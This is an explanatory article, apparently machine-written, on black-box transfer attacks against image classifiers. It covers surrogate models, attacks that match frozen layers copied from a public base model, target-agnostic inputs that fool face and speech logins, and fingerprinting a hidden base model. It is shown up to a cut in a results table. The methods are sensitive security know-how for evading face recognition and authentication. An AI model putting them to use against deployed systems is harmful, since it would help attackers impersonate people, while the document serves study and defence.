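# Black-box attacks that use a public model as a stand-in for a hidden one

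## What the attacker knows and what the target reveals

In a black-box attack on a classifier, the attacker tries to make a deployed model misclassify an input without access to the model's weights or training data. The attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, often up to a fixed number. One way around this limit is to use a second model that the attacker can inspect in full. The attacker finds a change to the input that makes the second model misclassify it, then submits the changed input to the hidden model.

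The hidden model is the target, and the model used in its place is the stand-in, which papers also call a surrogate, substitute or proxy. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the general idea to 1988 and the gradient-based methods now in use to two groups who worked independently in 2013.

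### Gradients and small changes

An image classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives a score for every class. The class with the highest score is the model's prediction. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the layers. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the correct label and calculates the loss, a single number that measures the error. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows which way to shift each weight to reduce the loss.

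Anyone who has the weights can run the same calculation for a different purpose. The attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. This input gradient, written ∇ₓL(g, x, y) for a model g, an image x and its true class y, gives for each pixel the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel value goes up. The fast gradient sign method, about the simplest attack there is, moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

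x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(g, x, y))

A stronger method, projected gradient descent, repeats the move in smaller steps and pulls the image back whenever it gets too far from the original. Both methods require g's weights, so an attacker cannot run them directly on a hidden model.

An adversarial example is a slightly changed image that the model gets wrong. The perturbation bound is the largest change the attacker may make, under a stated measure of distance. Most papers use an ℓp norm and require ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ is the changed one. This limits the change to any single pixel value when p = ∞, and the straight-line distance between the two images when p = 2. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) preferred DSSIM, which runs from 0 to 1 and tracks the structural changes people notice, because they thought ℓp distances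 fail to capture what a viewer sees as distortion.

These choices make success rates hard to compare across papers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) let each pixel of a handwritten digit change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 that recent work treats as a hard setting. They also pointed out that the same ε allows almost four times as much total change in a small colour image of 3,072 values as in a 784-pixel digit.

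Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack tries to make the model output any wrong class, for example so that a face classifier fails to recognise somebody. A targeted attack, which is much harder, tries to make the model output one particular wrong class, so that the attacker passes for a specific other person.

The success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the target misclassifies as intended, but researchers define misclassification slightly differently. Papernot's group required only that the target's answer change. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, instead compares the answer with the true class, and notes that the two definitions are equivalent if researchers attack only images that the target originally classified correctly. The printed formula in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*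 (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) omits this restriction, so it would count some of the target's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

### The problem stated formally

Write f for the target and g for the stand-in. The attacker holds g with all its weights, an image x of true class y, a perturbation bound ε and a query budget Q, which is the largest number of inputs the attacker may submit to f. The attacker can choose each of these inputs after reading the answers to the earlier ones. With d as the measure of distance, the task is to find an x′ such that

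d(x′, x) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y (untargeted), or

d(x′, x) ≤ ε and f(x′) = t, for a chosen class t ≠ y (targeted).

Under hard-label feedback, f returns only its top class, while under score feedback it also returns confidence values for every class or for the top few. Scores are much more useful to an attacker who searches by trial and error, because a drop in confidence from 0.97 to 0.95 shows that the last change helped. With only a label, the attacker sees no change until the attack has worked.

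If the final x′ counts towards the query budget, an attacker with Q = 1 can't use f's answers to improve x′. The attacker has to construct it using only the stand-in g, which makes this a transfer attack. A query-only attack ignores g and searches using only f's answers. A combined attack uses both g and f's answers.

A little calculus shows what a transfer attack depends on. Suppose the attacker takes a small step of length η along g's input gradient. To a first approximation, f's loss then changes by η · ‖∇ₓL(f, x, y)‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the input gradients of the two models. The cosine is the gradient similarity:

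cos θ = ∇ₓL(g, x, y) · ∇ₓL(f, x, y) / (‖∇ₓL(g, x, y)‖ ‖∇ₓL(f, x, y)‖)

The cosine similarity between the loss gradients of the stand-in g and the target f measures how well a small step computed on g works against f. At 1, the step works as well as one of the same length computed on f. At 0, it does not change f's loss to first order. The attacker cannot compute this similarity without f's gradient, but researchers who have both models can, and they use it to explain why some stand-ins work better than others. It describes small steps at one point, so it is only a rough guide to a full attack with a sizeable ε.

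### How the stand-in is related to the target

For their experiments, Wang and colleagues built a private classifier that recognises the faces of 65 celebrities. They started from VGG-Face, a public 16-layer network trained on 2.6 million images to recognise 2,622 people, none of them among the 65. They copied every layer except the last, added a new last layer with 65 outputs, and trained the result on 90 photographs of each celebrity. This is called fine-tuning. VGG-Face is the base model, which they call the Teacher, and the private classifier is the fine-tuned model, which they call the Student. The person fine-tuning a model can freeze some of the copied layers, which keeps their weights identical to the base model's, or let training adjust all of them.

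Fine-tuning appeals to the owner because it can produce an accurate classifier from little data. In a smaller trial with 10 photographs per person, the fine-tuned classifier reached 93.47% accuracy, while the same architecture trained from random weights did little better than guessing.

Suppose the attacker's stand-in g is VGG-Face itself, the base from which the owner fine-tuned f. Any layers that stayed frozen are identical in the two models, so the attacker has a copy of part of the target. But g gives scores for 2,622 other people and none for the 65, so the attacker cannot raise g's loss on the correct name and has to work on the internal layers.

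The stand-in g could also be somebody else's classifier for the same 65 celebrities, trained on other photographs from other starting weights. Its output classes match those of the target f, so the attacker can apply the gradient methods to g unchanged. The two models' weights have nothing in common, so anything that transfers from g to f does so because learning the same task gave them similar boundaries between classes. The attacker also needs such a model to be available. Celebrities' photographs are easy to collect, but if f recognised the 65 employees of a private firm, there would be no public model of those people. The attacker would then have to use a model with different classes and find a way to match its labels to f's.

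Third, the attacker can train g on f's own answers. Papernot and colleagues introduced this approach in 2016 against a digit classifier, hosted by the company MetaMind, that returned only labels. They drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad, submitted them, and trained a first stand-in on the labels that came back. To make more training images, they took a step from each image in the direction that changed the stand-in's output fastest, then had the target label the enlarged set. Each round doubled the set, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. The finished stand-in classified only 67.00% of digits correctly, but copying the target's boundaries evidently matters more here than accuracy, because MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on the stand-in at ε = 0.3. That rate rose to 84.24% when the researchers started from 150 images of a standard test set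 instead.

This third route takes many queries for the face classifier. The same group started from 500 or 1,000 images when they turned to traffic signs, and doubling 500 six times gives 32,000. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* that a tight limit on queries stops an attacker from gathering enough answers to copy a fine-tuned model. The limit does not prevent attacks that rely on the other two relations, because in those cases g exists before the attacker sends any queries.

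### Two sets of assumptions about the attacker

Wang and colleagues set out the standard assumptions for an attack through the base model. For attacks through an independently trained public model, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) give the clearest statement in *PUBDEF*, where they define a "transfer attack with public models" in order to build a defence against it.

| | Wang and colleagues | Sitawarin and colleagues |
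|---|---|---|
| Model the attacker holds | The base of the target | Any public model for the target's own task |
| Knowledge about the target | Its base, and which layers stayed frozen | Its task |
| Training by the attacker | The attack needs none | Not allowed |
| Inputs to the target | One, the adversarial example itself | One or more, with no query-based search |
| Goal | Targeted or untargeted | Untargeted |
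| Limit on the change | DSSIM | ℓp norm |

Neither attacker is strictly stronger than the other. In the face example, VGG-Face recognises different people from the target, so it does a different task and would not qualify as a public model under the second definition. A classifier that recognises the same 65 people as the target is no use to the first attacker if its weights have a different history.

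The first set of assumptions gives the attacker a lot of inside knowledge. Wang's group argue that this knowledge is easy to get, because service providers such as Google Cloud publish official tutorials that reveal which base model to start from and which layers to freeze. They add that an attacker could gain access to even a proprietary base model by posing as a customer who wants to fine-tune it. Both arguments seem reasonable if the owner follows the tutorial, but weaker if the owner picks an obscure base model or retrains every layer. The group later relax the assumptions to allow for those cases, and the attack then takes a few more queries.

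Sitawarin's group chose their restrictions to focus on attacks that still work when a model's owner uses existing safeguards, such as hiding the weights, returning only the top class, limiting the rate of requests and watching for suspicious patterns. They rule out query-based search partly because a single failed attempt may expose the attacker in tasks such as authentication or malware detection. They rule out training a model because a suitable dataset may not be public, or because the expertise and computing may cost more than the attack would earn.

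The ban on training is the harder of the two to justify. In Wang's small trial, ten photographs per person were enough to train a decent face classifier, and an attacker targeting a celebrity recogniser can find that many of a celebrity. The ban looks more realistic for malware or medical images, where data is scarce. The ban on search also depends on the application. It is realistic for a door that sounds an alarm, but much less so for a photo-tagging service that accepts requests all day.

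In the second setting, an attacker with *s* public models and *a* attack algorithms has *s* · *a* candidate images for each photograph and must choose which to submit. The paper's tests use 24 models and 11 algorithms per dataset, which gives 264 combinations. Sitawarin's group assumes that the attacker knows the defender's strategy and picks the best combination. A real attacker with one attempt would have to guess, so this assumption is cautious from the defender's point of view but overstates what a single blind submission would achieve.

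### Checking the word "black-box"

By NIST's definitions, the targets that Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues describe as black boxes are closer to gray boxes. In those definitions, Vassilev and colleagues say that a black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system, and may have query access but no other information about how the model was trained. An attacker who knows the base model and the frozen layers already knows a good deal about the training. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything between no knowledge and full knowledge, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) defines black-box attacks equally strictly, allowing no knowledge of the model's internals, training process or datasets.

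Arakelyan and colleagues define the grey area precisely by describing a target in terms of its training data, its weights, its base model, and the mode and depth of its fine-tuning. An attack is black-box if the attacker knows none of these, white-box if the attacker knows all of them, and grey-box otherwise. In their experiments the attacker always knows at least the base. Wang's attack is grey-box under this definition, because the attacker knows the base and the depth of fine-tuning but not the data or the final weights. Sitawarin's attacker knows none of these things, so that attack is black-box by every definition here. Both settings are commonly called black-box, which makes sense only if the word describes what the attacker can see of f itself, regardless of what the attacker knows about the model it was fine-tuned from.

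The meaning of "white-box" also varies, even within NIST's document. The general definition includes knowledge of the training data, but the description of white-box evasion ("evasion" is NIST's term for attacks with adversarial examples) mentions only architecture and parameters. The narrower meaning applies to a stand-in, because public weights are often released without the training data.

NIST calls attacks under hard-label feedback decision-based and those under score feedback score-based. It has no separate class for attacks on services that return only the top few scores. In describing transfer, NIST says that an attacker typically trains a substitute, which somewhat underplays the option of downloading a model. It also reports that Papernot's group trained their substitute with score-based queries, but the group's own paper says the attacker saw only labels, which makes the result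 more impressive than NIST's description suggests.

### Which combinations researchers have studied

Suya and colleagues wanted to know whether the attacks that researchers compare make the same assumptions. They sorted work from 2014 to 2023 along four axes.

- **Query access** is whether the attacker can submit inputs and learn from the answers before the final attempt. Someone who sends malware to a victim and never sees the victim's filter respond has no such access. Wang's single-query attack falls on this side too, since its one query is the attack.
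- **Feedback** is the top label alone, scores for the top k classes, or scores for all of them. Even k = 1 gives more than a bare label, because the confidence comes with it.
- **Quality of auxiliary data** measures how far the data the attacker starts with resembles the target's training data. The survey distinguishes no overlap, partial overlap and complete overlap, and compares the underlying distributions, so two different photographs of dogs can count as similar.
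- **Quantity of auxiliary data** is either enough to train a useful model or not enough.

Feedback matters only to an attacker with query access, so the first two axes give four columns. The two data axes give six rows. The survey found no attack designed for 12 of the resulting 24 cells.

The survey treats public models as a sub-axis rather than a separate axis, reasoning that a downloaded model indirectly carries its training data. An attacker who has only such a model counts as having no data of their own and is assigned to a row based on the overlap between the model's training data and the target's.

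This is sensible for independently trained models, but the survey's table doesn't record shared weights, which matter when the stand-in is the target's base. VGG-Face was trained on photographs of different people, which would probably count as partial overlap. An independently trained classifier of the same 65 celebrities would count as complete overlap. The scheme therefore ranks an attacker with that classifier as better placed than one with VGG-Face, although only VGG-Face may contain layers that the target runs.

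In eight of the empty cells, the attacker has plenty of data, but it overlaps only partly or not at all with the target's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because attackers can easily gather loosely similar images from the internet but can rarely sample from a company's private collection. Most of the remaining empty cells involve top-k feedback. Only one attack in the survey explicitly exploits it, though commercial services often work this way; Clarifai, for example, returned scores for at most 200 classes. Suya and colleagues suspect that this gap reflects technical difficulty as well as neglect, because when they adapted a strong full-score attack to top-k feedback, a method that used only labels still mostly beat it.

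Public models combined with queries appear in only one of the 24 cells, the one with complete overlap and scores for every class. So as of 2023, the survey had no entry for an attacker who downloads a public model and queries a service that returns only a name, which is all a cautious owner would let the face classifier return.

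## Attacking a fine-tuned model through layers copied from its base

The owner of a fine-tuned model chooses how many of the layers copied from the base to freeze, which means keeping their weights unchanged during training. Suppose the base has N layers and the owner replaces only the last, as in the face example, then freezes the first K. When K = N − 1, training changes only the new last layer. The copied layers then act as a fixed feature extractor, turning each image into a list of numbers, called features, that the new layer is trained to classify. When K = 0, training can change every weight.

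The best K depends on the task and on how much private data there is. Wang and colleagues tried several values on each of four tasks and attacked the most accurate model for each. For faces, that model froze 15 of the base's 16 layers and reached 98.55% accuracy, while retraining every layer gave 75.85%. For traffic signs, which look much less like the everyday photographs their base model learned from, training only the last layer gave 62.51%, while freezing the first 10 layers gave 96.16%.

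When the researchers cut the face data from 90 photographs per person to 50, the model with 15 frozen layers still reached 97.69%, but one with 13 fell to 19.1%. An owner with few images therefore has a strong reason to freeze nearly every layer, and an attacker who downloads the base then has nearly the whole model.

### Matching the output of a frozen layer

The attack starts from two images. The source image x is the one the attacker will change, and the target image xₜ shows the person the attacker wants to pass for. Write g_K(·) for the output of layer K in the base model g. The attacker looks for a changed image x′ that solves

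minimise ‖g_K(x′) − g_K(xₜ)‖₂ subject to d(x′, x) < ε

x′ should look like the source image to a person but produce activations at layer K similar to the target image's. Computing x′ uses only the base model's internal layers, so it doesn't matter that the base model and the owner's model have different output classes.

Suppose x′ and xₜ produce exactly the same output at layer K of the base. The first K layers of the fine-tuned model f are identical to the base's, so layer K + 1 of f receives the same input for both. That layer and every later one therefore produce the same output for both, and f gives them the same label. This holds whatever weights the later layers learned from the private data. Some networks, such as ResNet50, have shortcut connections that skip layers, but the argument still holds if the attacker matches the output of a whole block, because each block takes its input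 only from the block before.

To solve the problem, Wang's group replaced the hard limit with a penalty:

minimise ‖g_K(x′) − g_K(xₜ)‖₂ + λ · max(d(x′, x) − ε, 0)²

The second term is zero while the change stays within the bound and, with a large λ, rises steeply once the change exceeds it. Optimising one pair of images took 2,000 steps, about two minutes on a single graphics card.

The usual untargeted method, raising the loss on the correct class, isn't available here. The researchers instead took five target images x₁, …, x₅ from different classes and minimised the distance to whichever was nearest:

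minimise minᵢ ‖g_K(x′) − g_K(xᵢ)‖₂ subject to d(x′, x) < ε

The five images only give the search a direction, and the resulting wrong label may not be the class of any of them.

### Measuring the change to the image

The distance d is DSSIM, which derives from a similarity score called SSIM. For two images a and b with mean pixel values μ, standard deviations σ and covariance σ_ab,

SSIM(a, b) = [(2μ_aμ_b + C₁) / (μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)] · [(2σ_aσ_b + C₂) / (σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂)] · [(σ_ab + C₃) / (σ_aσ_b + C₃)]

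DSSIM(a, b) = (1 − SSIM(a, b)) / 2

The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern, and the C's are small constants. Suppose every pixel in an image is brightened by 10, raising the mean from 100 to 110. Contrast and pattern stay the same, so only the first factor drops, to about 0.9955, and DSSIM is about 0.0023. An ℓ₂ norm would count the same edit as a change to every pixel. The experiments used a version that repeats the comparison at several resolutions.

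For faces, the researchers chose a DSSIM bound of 0.003 after examining the images and seeing no change. When they instead used an ℓ₂ limit set to give a similar success rate, the attack often left marks like tattoos on the faces. *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep Models*, an earlier poster on the same attack by Wang, Yao and colleagues, reports that the DSSIM version hides most of its changes in hair and around the edges of the face. The researchers made these visual judgements themselves, without a panel of independent viewers.

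### How close the match has to be

The limit on the change usually rules out an exact match. Wang and colleagues don't say how close the match needs to be, but a short calculation gives a sufficient condition.

Let D = ‖g_K(x′) − g_K(xₜ)‖₂ be the distance that remains after the attack. The layers of f after K turn a layer-K output z into a score s_c(z) for each class c. Assume each score is L-Lipschitz, which means that moving z by some distance never changes the score by more than L times that distance. Let t be the class that f gives the target image, and let m be the margin by which t beats its nearest rival there. Going from the target image's output to that of x′ can lower t's score by at most L · D and raise a rival's by at most L · D. For every other class c,

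s_t(g_K(x′)) − s_c(g_K(x′)) ≥ m − 2LD

If 2LD < m, the right-hand side is positive and x′ gets the label t.

With invented values of L = 0.5 and m = 4, a distance of 3 makes 2LD equal to 3, so t still leads by at least 1 and the attack must succeed. A distance of 5 makes 2LD equal to 5, which exceeds m, so success is no longer guaranteed. The attack may well succeed anyway, because the calculation assumes that t's score falls and a rival's rises at the same time, each as fast as L permits.

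The attacker can't check this condition, since L and m depend on layers that only the owner has, but it helps explain which models are easy to attack. When only the last layer is new, each score is a weighted sum of the features, and L is the length of the longest weight vector. Each additional layer after K can stretch distances further, so L may be much larger when K is small, and the attacker then needs a closer match.

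### Results on four tasks

VGG16 and ResNet50 are general-purpose networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs. The "private" data came from research collections with 5,850 to 39,209 training images, none of which the attack used. For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 random pairs of source and target images from photographs that the fine-tuned model classified correctly and had not seen in training.

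| Task | Base model | Frozen layers | Accuracy | DSSIM bound | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 65 people | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises, 1,000 people | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, 43 types | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 0.01 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers, 102 types | ResNet50 | None | 95.59% | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

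The face result is strong because random pairing makes the attack harder. Many of the pairs required passing a man off as a woman or the reverse, whereas a real attacker could pick a celebrity who already looks similar.

Randomly deleting 2% of the pixels cut the iris model's accuracy to 51.93%, so much of the 100% untargeted success rate probably reflects the model's sensitivity to noise. Noise can't explain the 95.9% targeted success rate, though, because a random error would match the chosen person only about once in a thousand tries.

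For traffic signs, the attack nearly always made the model misclassify the image, but it produced the chosen class less than half the time. This fits the margin condition, since the six layers after the matched one can amplify any remaining distance. The bound for this task is uncertain because the paper gives 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another, with identical success rates.

Wang's group concluded from the table that the attack's success depends strongly on how the owner fine-tuned the model. The four tasks are weak evidence for this because they differ in data, base model and bound, but another of the group's experiments offers a better comparison. They trained a second classifier on the same 102 flower types, freezing all of VGG16 except the last layer. At the same bound of 0.003, the targeted attack succeeded 99.4% of the time on this classifier, compared with 1.1% on the first. The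 two classifiers have different base models, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by architecture alone. The second classifier was also less accurate, at 82.25% compared with 95.59%.

That second classifier came from one of three trials based on tutorials from Google, Microsoft and the PyTorch project. Google's default freezes every layer but the last, and the attack fooled the resulting classifier of five flower types 96.5% of the time at a bound of only 0.001. On PyTorch's example, which tells ants from bees, the rate was 88.0% at the same bound. The 88.0% is less impressive than it looks because, with only two classes, any mistake produces the class the attacker wants.

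The researchers also made ordinary adversarial examples against the base model's own classifier and submitted them to the fine-tuned model. Fewer than 0.3% worked on any of the four tasks. They attribute the failures to the new last layer, whose class boundaries differ from those of the old one.

### Matching the wrong layer

An attacker who doesn't know K has to guess, and how much a wrong guess weakens the attack depends on whether it is too high or too low. Against the face model, whose last frozen layer was 15, the targeted attack still succeeded more than 88.4% of the time when it matched layer 13 or 14, but at most 1.2% of the time at layer 10 and below. Targeted success against the iris model also dropped, to below 40% at layer 10 and below.

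These shallower layers were also frozen, so an exact match at any of them would have produced the same label. But early layers respond to lines and edges, which a small change to the image can barely alter, so the altered image stays far from a match.

With traffic signs, the attack succeeded most often when it targeted layer 10, the last frozen layer, and less often at earlier or later layers. The owner's training had changed the weights after layer 10, so an x′ made to target a later layer matched outputs that the fine-tuned model no longer produces.

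An attacker who can make a few queries can search for the layer where the attack works best by starting at the deepest layer and moving to earlier ones, testing a few image pairs at each. The researchers also describe a way to recognise models fine-tuned with all but the last layer frozen, and the same method identifies the base model.

### Layers that the owner retrained

Retraining every layer seems to have stopped the attack on the flower model in the table, but it did not in the PyTorch trial, where targeted success against the ants-and-bees model fell only from 88.0% to 87.4%.

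Extending the margin condition shows how both results can be true. Suppose retraining has moved layer K's output by at most r for each of the two images x′ and xₜ. The distance between their outputs in the fine-tuned model is then at most D + 2r, so the label carries over whenever 2L(D + 2r) < m. With the earlier values of L = 0.5, m = 4 and D = 3, the guarantee holds if r is below 0.5. It depends on how far training moved the layer outputs, and training that can change every weight may still change them only slightly.

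The training settings are consistent with this. The PyTorch model trained for 25 passes through its data at a learning rate of 0.001, while the flower model trained for 150 passes at 0.01. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Wang and colleagues also think the light training explains their result, but they did not measure how much the weights changed.

Recent work has found the same weakness in newer base models. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, which are networks that output features instead of classes. Their objective is essentially the same as that of the 2018 attack, which they don't cite. Both try to bring the features of the changed image close to those of a chosen picture. Lei, Yang and colleagues produce the change differently, by training a second network,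 a generator, that takes any image and outputs a change made for it. The attacker therefore runs the optimisation once instead of for every pair of images. The generator's average success rate was above 99.9%, while a single fixed change added to every image averaged between 9% and 76%, depending on the owner's task.

Lei and colleagues tested ten small encoders and three datasets with ten classes each. With the encoder frozen, average targeted success ranged from 60.83% to 100%, depending on which dataset the attacker had trained the generator on and which the owner used. When the owner retrained the encoder as well, the averages for six encoders ranged from 84.26% to 100%. Lei and colleagues attribute this to pre-trained weights changing very little during further training, the same explanation as in the PyTorch case. Success rates on frozen CLIP, a public model trained on captioned images,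 were also high, averaging 89% or more.

These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success. The score counts every image that ends up with the chosen picture's label, including the roughly one in ten that already had it. The paper also gives no number for the perturbation bound, and the datasets are far simpler than one with 1,000 irises.

### Attacking without an image of the target class

All these targeted attacks need a picture of whatever the attacker wants the model to recognize. Pictures of a celebrity are easy to find, but the fingerprint or voice recording needed to attack a login system may be impossible to get. An attacker who had a recording of the right voice could perhaps log in just by playing it.

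Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, drop this requirement by exploiting the last layer. Let zᵢ be the i-th feature and w_{c,i} its weight in the score for class c. If the attacker can craft an input for which every feature except zᵢ is zero, then, leaving aside a constant, class c's score is w_{c,i} · zᵢ. The gap between two classes is

s₁ − s₂ = (w_{1,i} − w_{2,i}) · zᵢ

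which grows in proportion to zᵢ. Softmax, the function that converts scores into confidence values, then exponentiates the gap. Take invented weights of 0.02 and 0.01. At zᵢ = 40 the gap is 0.4 and a two-class model is about 60% confident. At zᵢ = 1,000 the gap is 10 and it is more than 99.99% confident, although the input resembles neither class.

The attacker doesn't know the weights, but some class nearly always has the largest one for feature i. So the attacker takes the features one at a time and, using only the base's feature extractor F, changes an input x to minimise

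γ(F(x)ᵢ − 1000)² + β Σ_{l≠i} max(F(x)_l, 0)²

The first term pushes the chosen feature towards 1,000, and the second pushes the others to zero or below. Negative values are fine because the network sets them to zero. VGG-Face has 4,096 features at this layer, so the attacker needs to make at most 4,096 inputs, and the same set can be used against any model fine-tuned from VGG-Face in this way.

When only the last layer of a face recognition model for five people was retrained, 87.82% of the crafted inputs were identified as one of them with at least 99% confidence. With 20 people, 79.16% were. Photographs of strangers were accepted 12.60% of the time by a model that relied on the same confidence threshold. Adding up to two more new layers lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, to 85.67%. Results were similar for speech models, where the attack succeeded 98.21% of the time with five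 spoken commands.

Rezaei and Liu also trained models with an extra class for unknown faces. This stopped all the strangers' photographs, but 78.24% of the crafted inputs still got through in one test. Adding training examples for the extra class lowered that rate to 41.40% at best, but the model's accuracy had by then dropped to 87.72%.

The attack has no perturbation bound and can start from a blank image, so its outputs aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, and a human guard would notice them. The attacker also doesn't choose which person the model recognizes, and a random match is of little use against a login that asks for a name first. Matching all five people at least once took 48 inputs on average. Matching all 20 took 413, or 2,836 when the owner had many more photographs of some people than of others.

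The crafted inputs are also easy to detect from the model's internal features. In normal face images, the largest feature averaged 23.86 and never exceeded 47.22, far below the attack's target of 1,000. When the researchers lowered the target to 200, the success rate fell to 0.27%, so an owner who rejects abnormally large features would stop the attack in this form.

### Attacking with the feature extractor alone

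An attacker who only wants some wrong answer can keep the change small and doesn't need pictures or labels from the private task. In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker knows only the feature extractor, and not even how many classes the owner's model has. The name refers to the missing last layer, which researchers call the head.

The first experiment was designed to show whether the attack needs the stand-in's head, which produces its class scores. It used separately trained models for the same ten-class task. The attack replaced the class scores with the distances from an image's features to the average features of each class. With a perturbation bound of 8/255, it cut the target's accuracy to 10.57%, compared with 11.01% for an ordinary transfer attack that used the head.

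That version still needs labelled images. The label-blind version uses the ImageNet classification head that comes with the public model. The attacker runs the clean image through the public model, picks one of the highest-ranked classes below the top one, and changes the image to raise that class's score. The image doesn't have to show anything from ImageNet. The attacker hopes that features which shift easily towards another ImageNet class will also shift across a boundary in the owner's model. Classes that the public model rated as more likely did make better targets.

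The researchers froze a ResNet50, trained a new last layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and attacked the model with perturbations of size 8/255. Its error rate rose from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so noise alone produced about half of the increase. The model was already weak before the attack, and the test covers only one easy dataset. The paper also names ResNet50 as the target but ResNet18 as the extractor attacked.

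This result seems to conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, whose adversarial examples against the base's own classifier almost never worked on the fine-tuned model. The difference is most likely due to the size of the change. Their method searches for the smallest change that crosses one of the base's boundaries, and there is little reason to expect that change to cross the fine-tuned model's boundaries, which lie elsewhere. The label-blind attack keeps altering the input within a fairly wide bound, and its target was a model that noise alone could often fool. So the earlier failure shows only that minimal adversarial examples for the base don't transfer to the fine-tuned model.

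Newer attacks leave out the head altogether. Arakelyan and colleagues simply push the features of x′ away from those of the clean image, maximising

1 − cos(g(x′), g(x))

where g now gives the base's features. They tried this on models fine-tuned from 21 public bases and found that, when the owner had trained only the new last layers, it came close to an attack with full access to the target.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) shows in a few examples why shared features are a better target than any one head. The researchers added two heads to the public vision model DINOv2, one to classify images and one to outline the objects in them. Attacks on the classification head left the outlines almost unchanged, and attacks on the outlining head failed to change the class in three of six images. Attacks on the shared features damaged both tasks.

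The setting now extends beyond pictures and speech to EEG recordings, which track electrical activity in the brain. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes an untargeted attack on private models built from public EEG encoders. The attacker sends no queries while making the adversarial example, but needs a small set of labelled recordings for the same task.

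## When the base is unknown or all its layers were retrained

Layer-matching attacks on a fine-tuned model require the attacker to know which public model the owner started from and which of the copied layers stayed unchanged. The owner can keep the base model secret and can also retrain every layer. Secrecy is weak protection, because an attacker with a list of likely bases can often identify the right one with a few hundred queries or fewer. Retraining can stop the attack or barely affect it, depending on how much it changes the network's internal outputs.

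### Finding the base from confidence values

Wang and colleagues designed a test for targets that return confidence values and whose owners retrained only the last layer. They assume the attacker can download every plausible base, arguing in 2018 that only a few high-quality public models existed for any common task.

Let F(x) be the features that the last copied layer produces for an image x. The fine-tuned model computes its class scores as

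s(x) = W · F(x) + b

where the owner's training set the weights W and the biases b. The attacker knows neither. But if the attacker constructs an image for which every feature is zero, W drops out and the scores equal b. Constructing it takes only the base. The attacker runs the same optimisation as in the attack itself, with a list of zeros as the goal instead of another image's features.

The biases turn out to differ little between classes, so the target then spreads its confidence almost evenly. Wang's group measured the evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. For confidence values p₁, …, p_c it is

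G = (1 / 2c) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ|

G is 0 when every class gets the same confidence and (c − 1)/c when one class gets all the confidence, where c is the number of classes. For the classifier of 65 faces, that maximum is about 0.985. In seven fine-tuned models, the biases alone gave G values below 0.011, while ordinary test images gave values from 0.648 to 0.999.

An image that zeroes the features of one base doesn't zero those of another. The attacker therefore makes images for each candidate, submits them all, and looks for the candidate whose images flatten the target's output. The seven models came from seven different bases, and the researchers made ten images per candidate, so checking one model against all seven candidates took 70 queries. G averaged at most 0.058 when the candidate was right and at least 0.443 when it was wrong. The test also distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3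 that differ only in their weights, and correctly identified the base of the models built from the Google, Microsoft and PyTorch tutorials.

The test fails when the owner retrained more than the last layer. For the traffic-sign and flower models, G stayed above 0.839 whichever candidate the researchers tried. An attacker who sees only high values of G can't tell whether the base is missing from the list or the owner retrained more layers. Wang's group say that the attack will be less effective in both cases, and that an attacker can use the test to choose easier targets. This slightly understates the attack's effectiveness, since nearly every untargeted attack on the traffic-sign model still worked.

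### Finding the base from labels alone

A service that returns only its top class gives the attacker no confidence values to compare. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed a test for this case in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*.

The attacker takes an ordinary photograph x and a candidate base with feature extractor F, and searches for a second image x′ that minimises

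‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂

with every pixel value between 0 and 255. This is the 2018 attack's objective without the perturbation bound. The search starts from plain grey and runs for 30,000 steps, and the result usually looks more like patterned noise than like the photograph. The attacker keeps the pair only if the candidate base itself gives both images the same label.

The attacker then submits both images to the target. If the target uses F, it computes nearly the same features for both and should give them the same label, whatever that label is. If it uses another base, x′ is effectively noise and the labels should usually differ. The attacker repeats this with many pairs for each candidate and picks the candidate with the largest share of matching labels. For a target with c classes, random labels would match 1/c of the time, so the attacker rejects every candidate if the largest share is below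 1.5/c or 0.3, whichever is higher.

Chen's group tried this on 126 models they had fine-tuned from seven bases on six datasets, keeping the copied layers frozen. Two of the bases shared the same AlexNet architecture but were trained by different organisations.

| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Correct base named | Models that passed a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.68% | 0 of 126 |
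| 5 | 70 | 84.13% | 0 of 126 |
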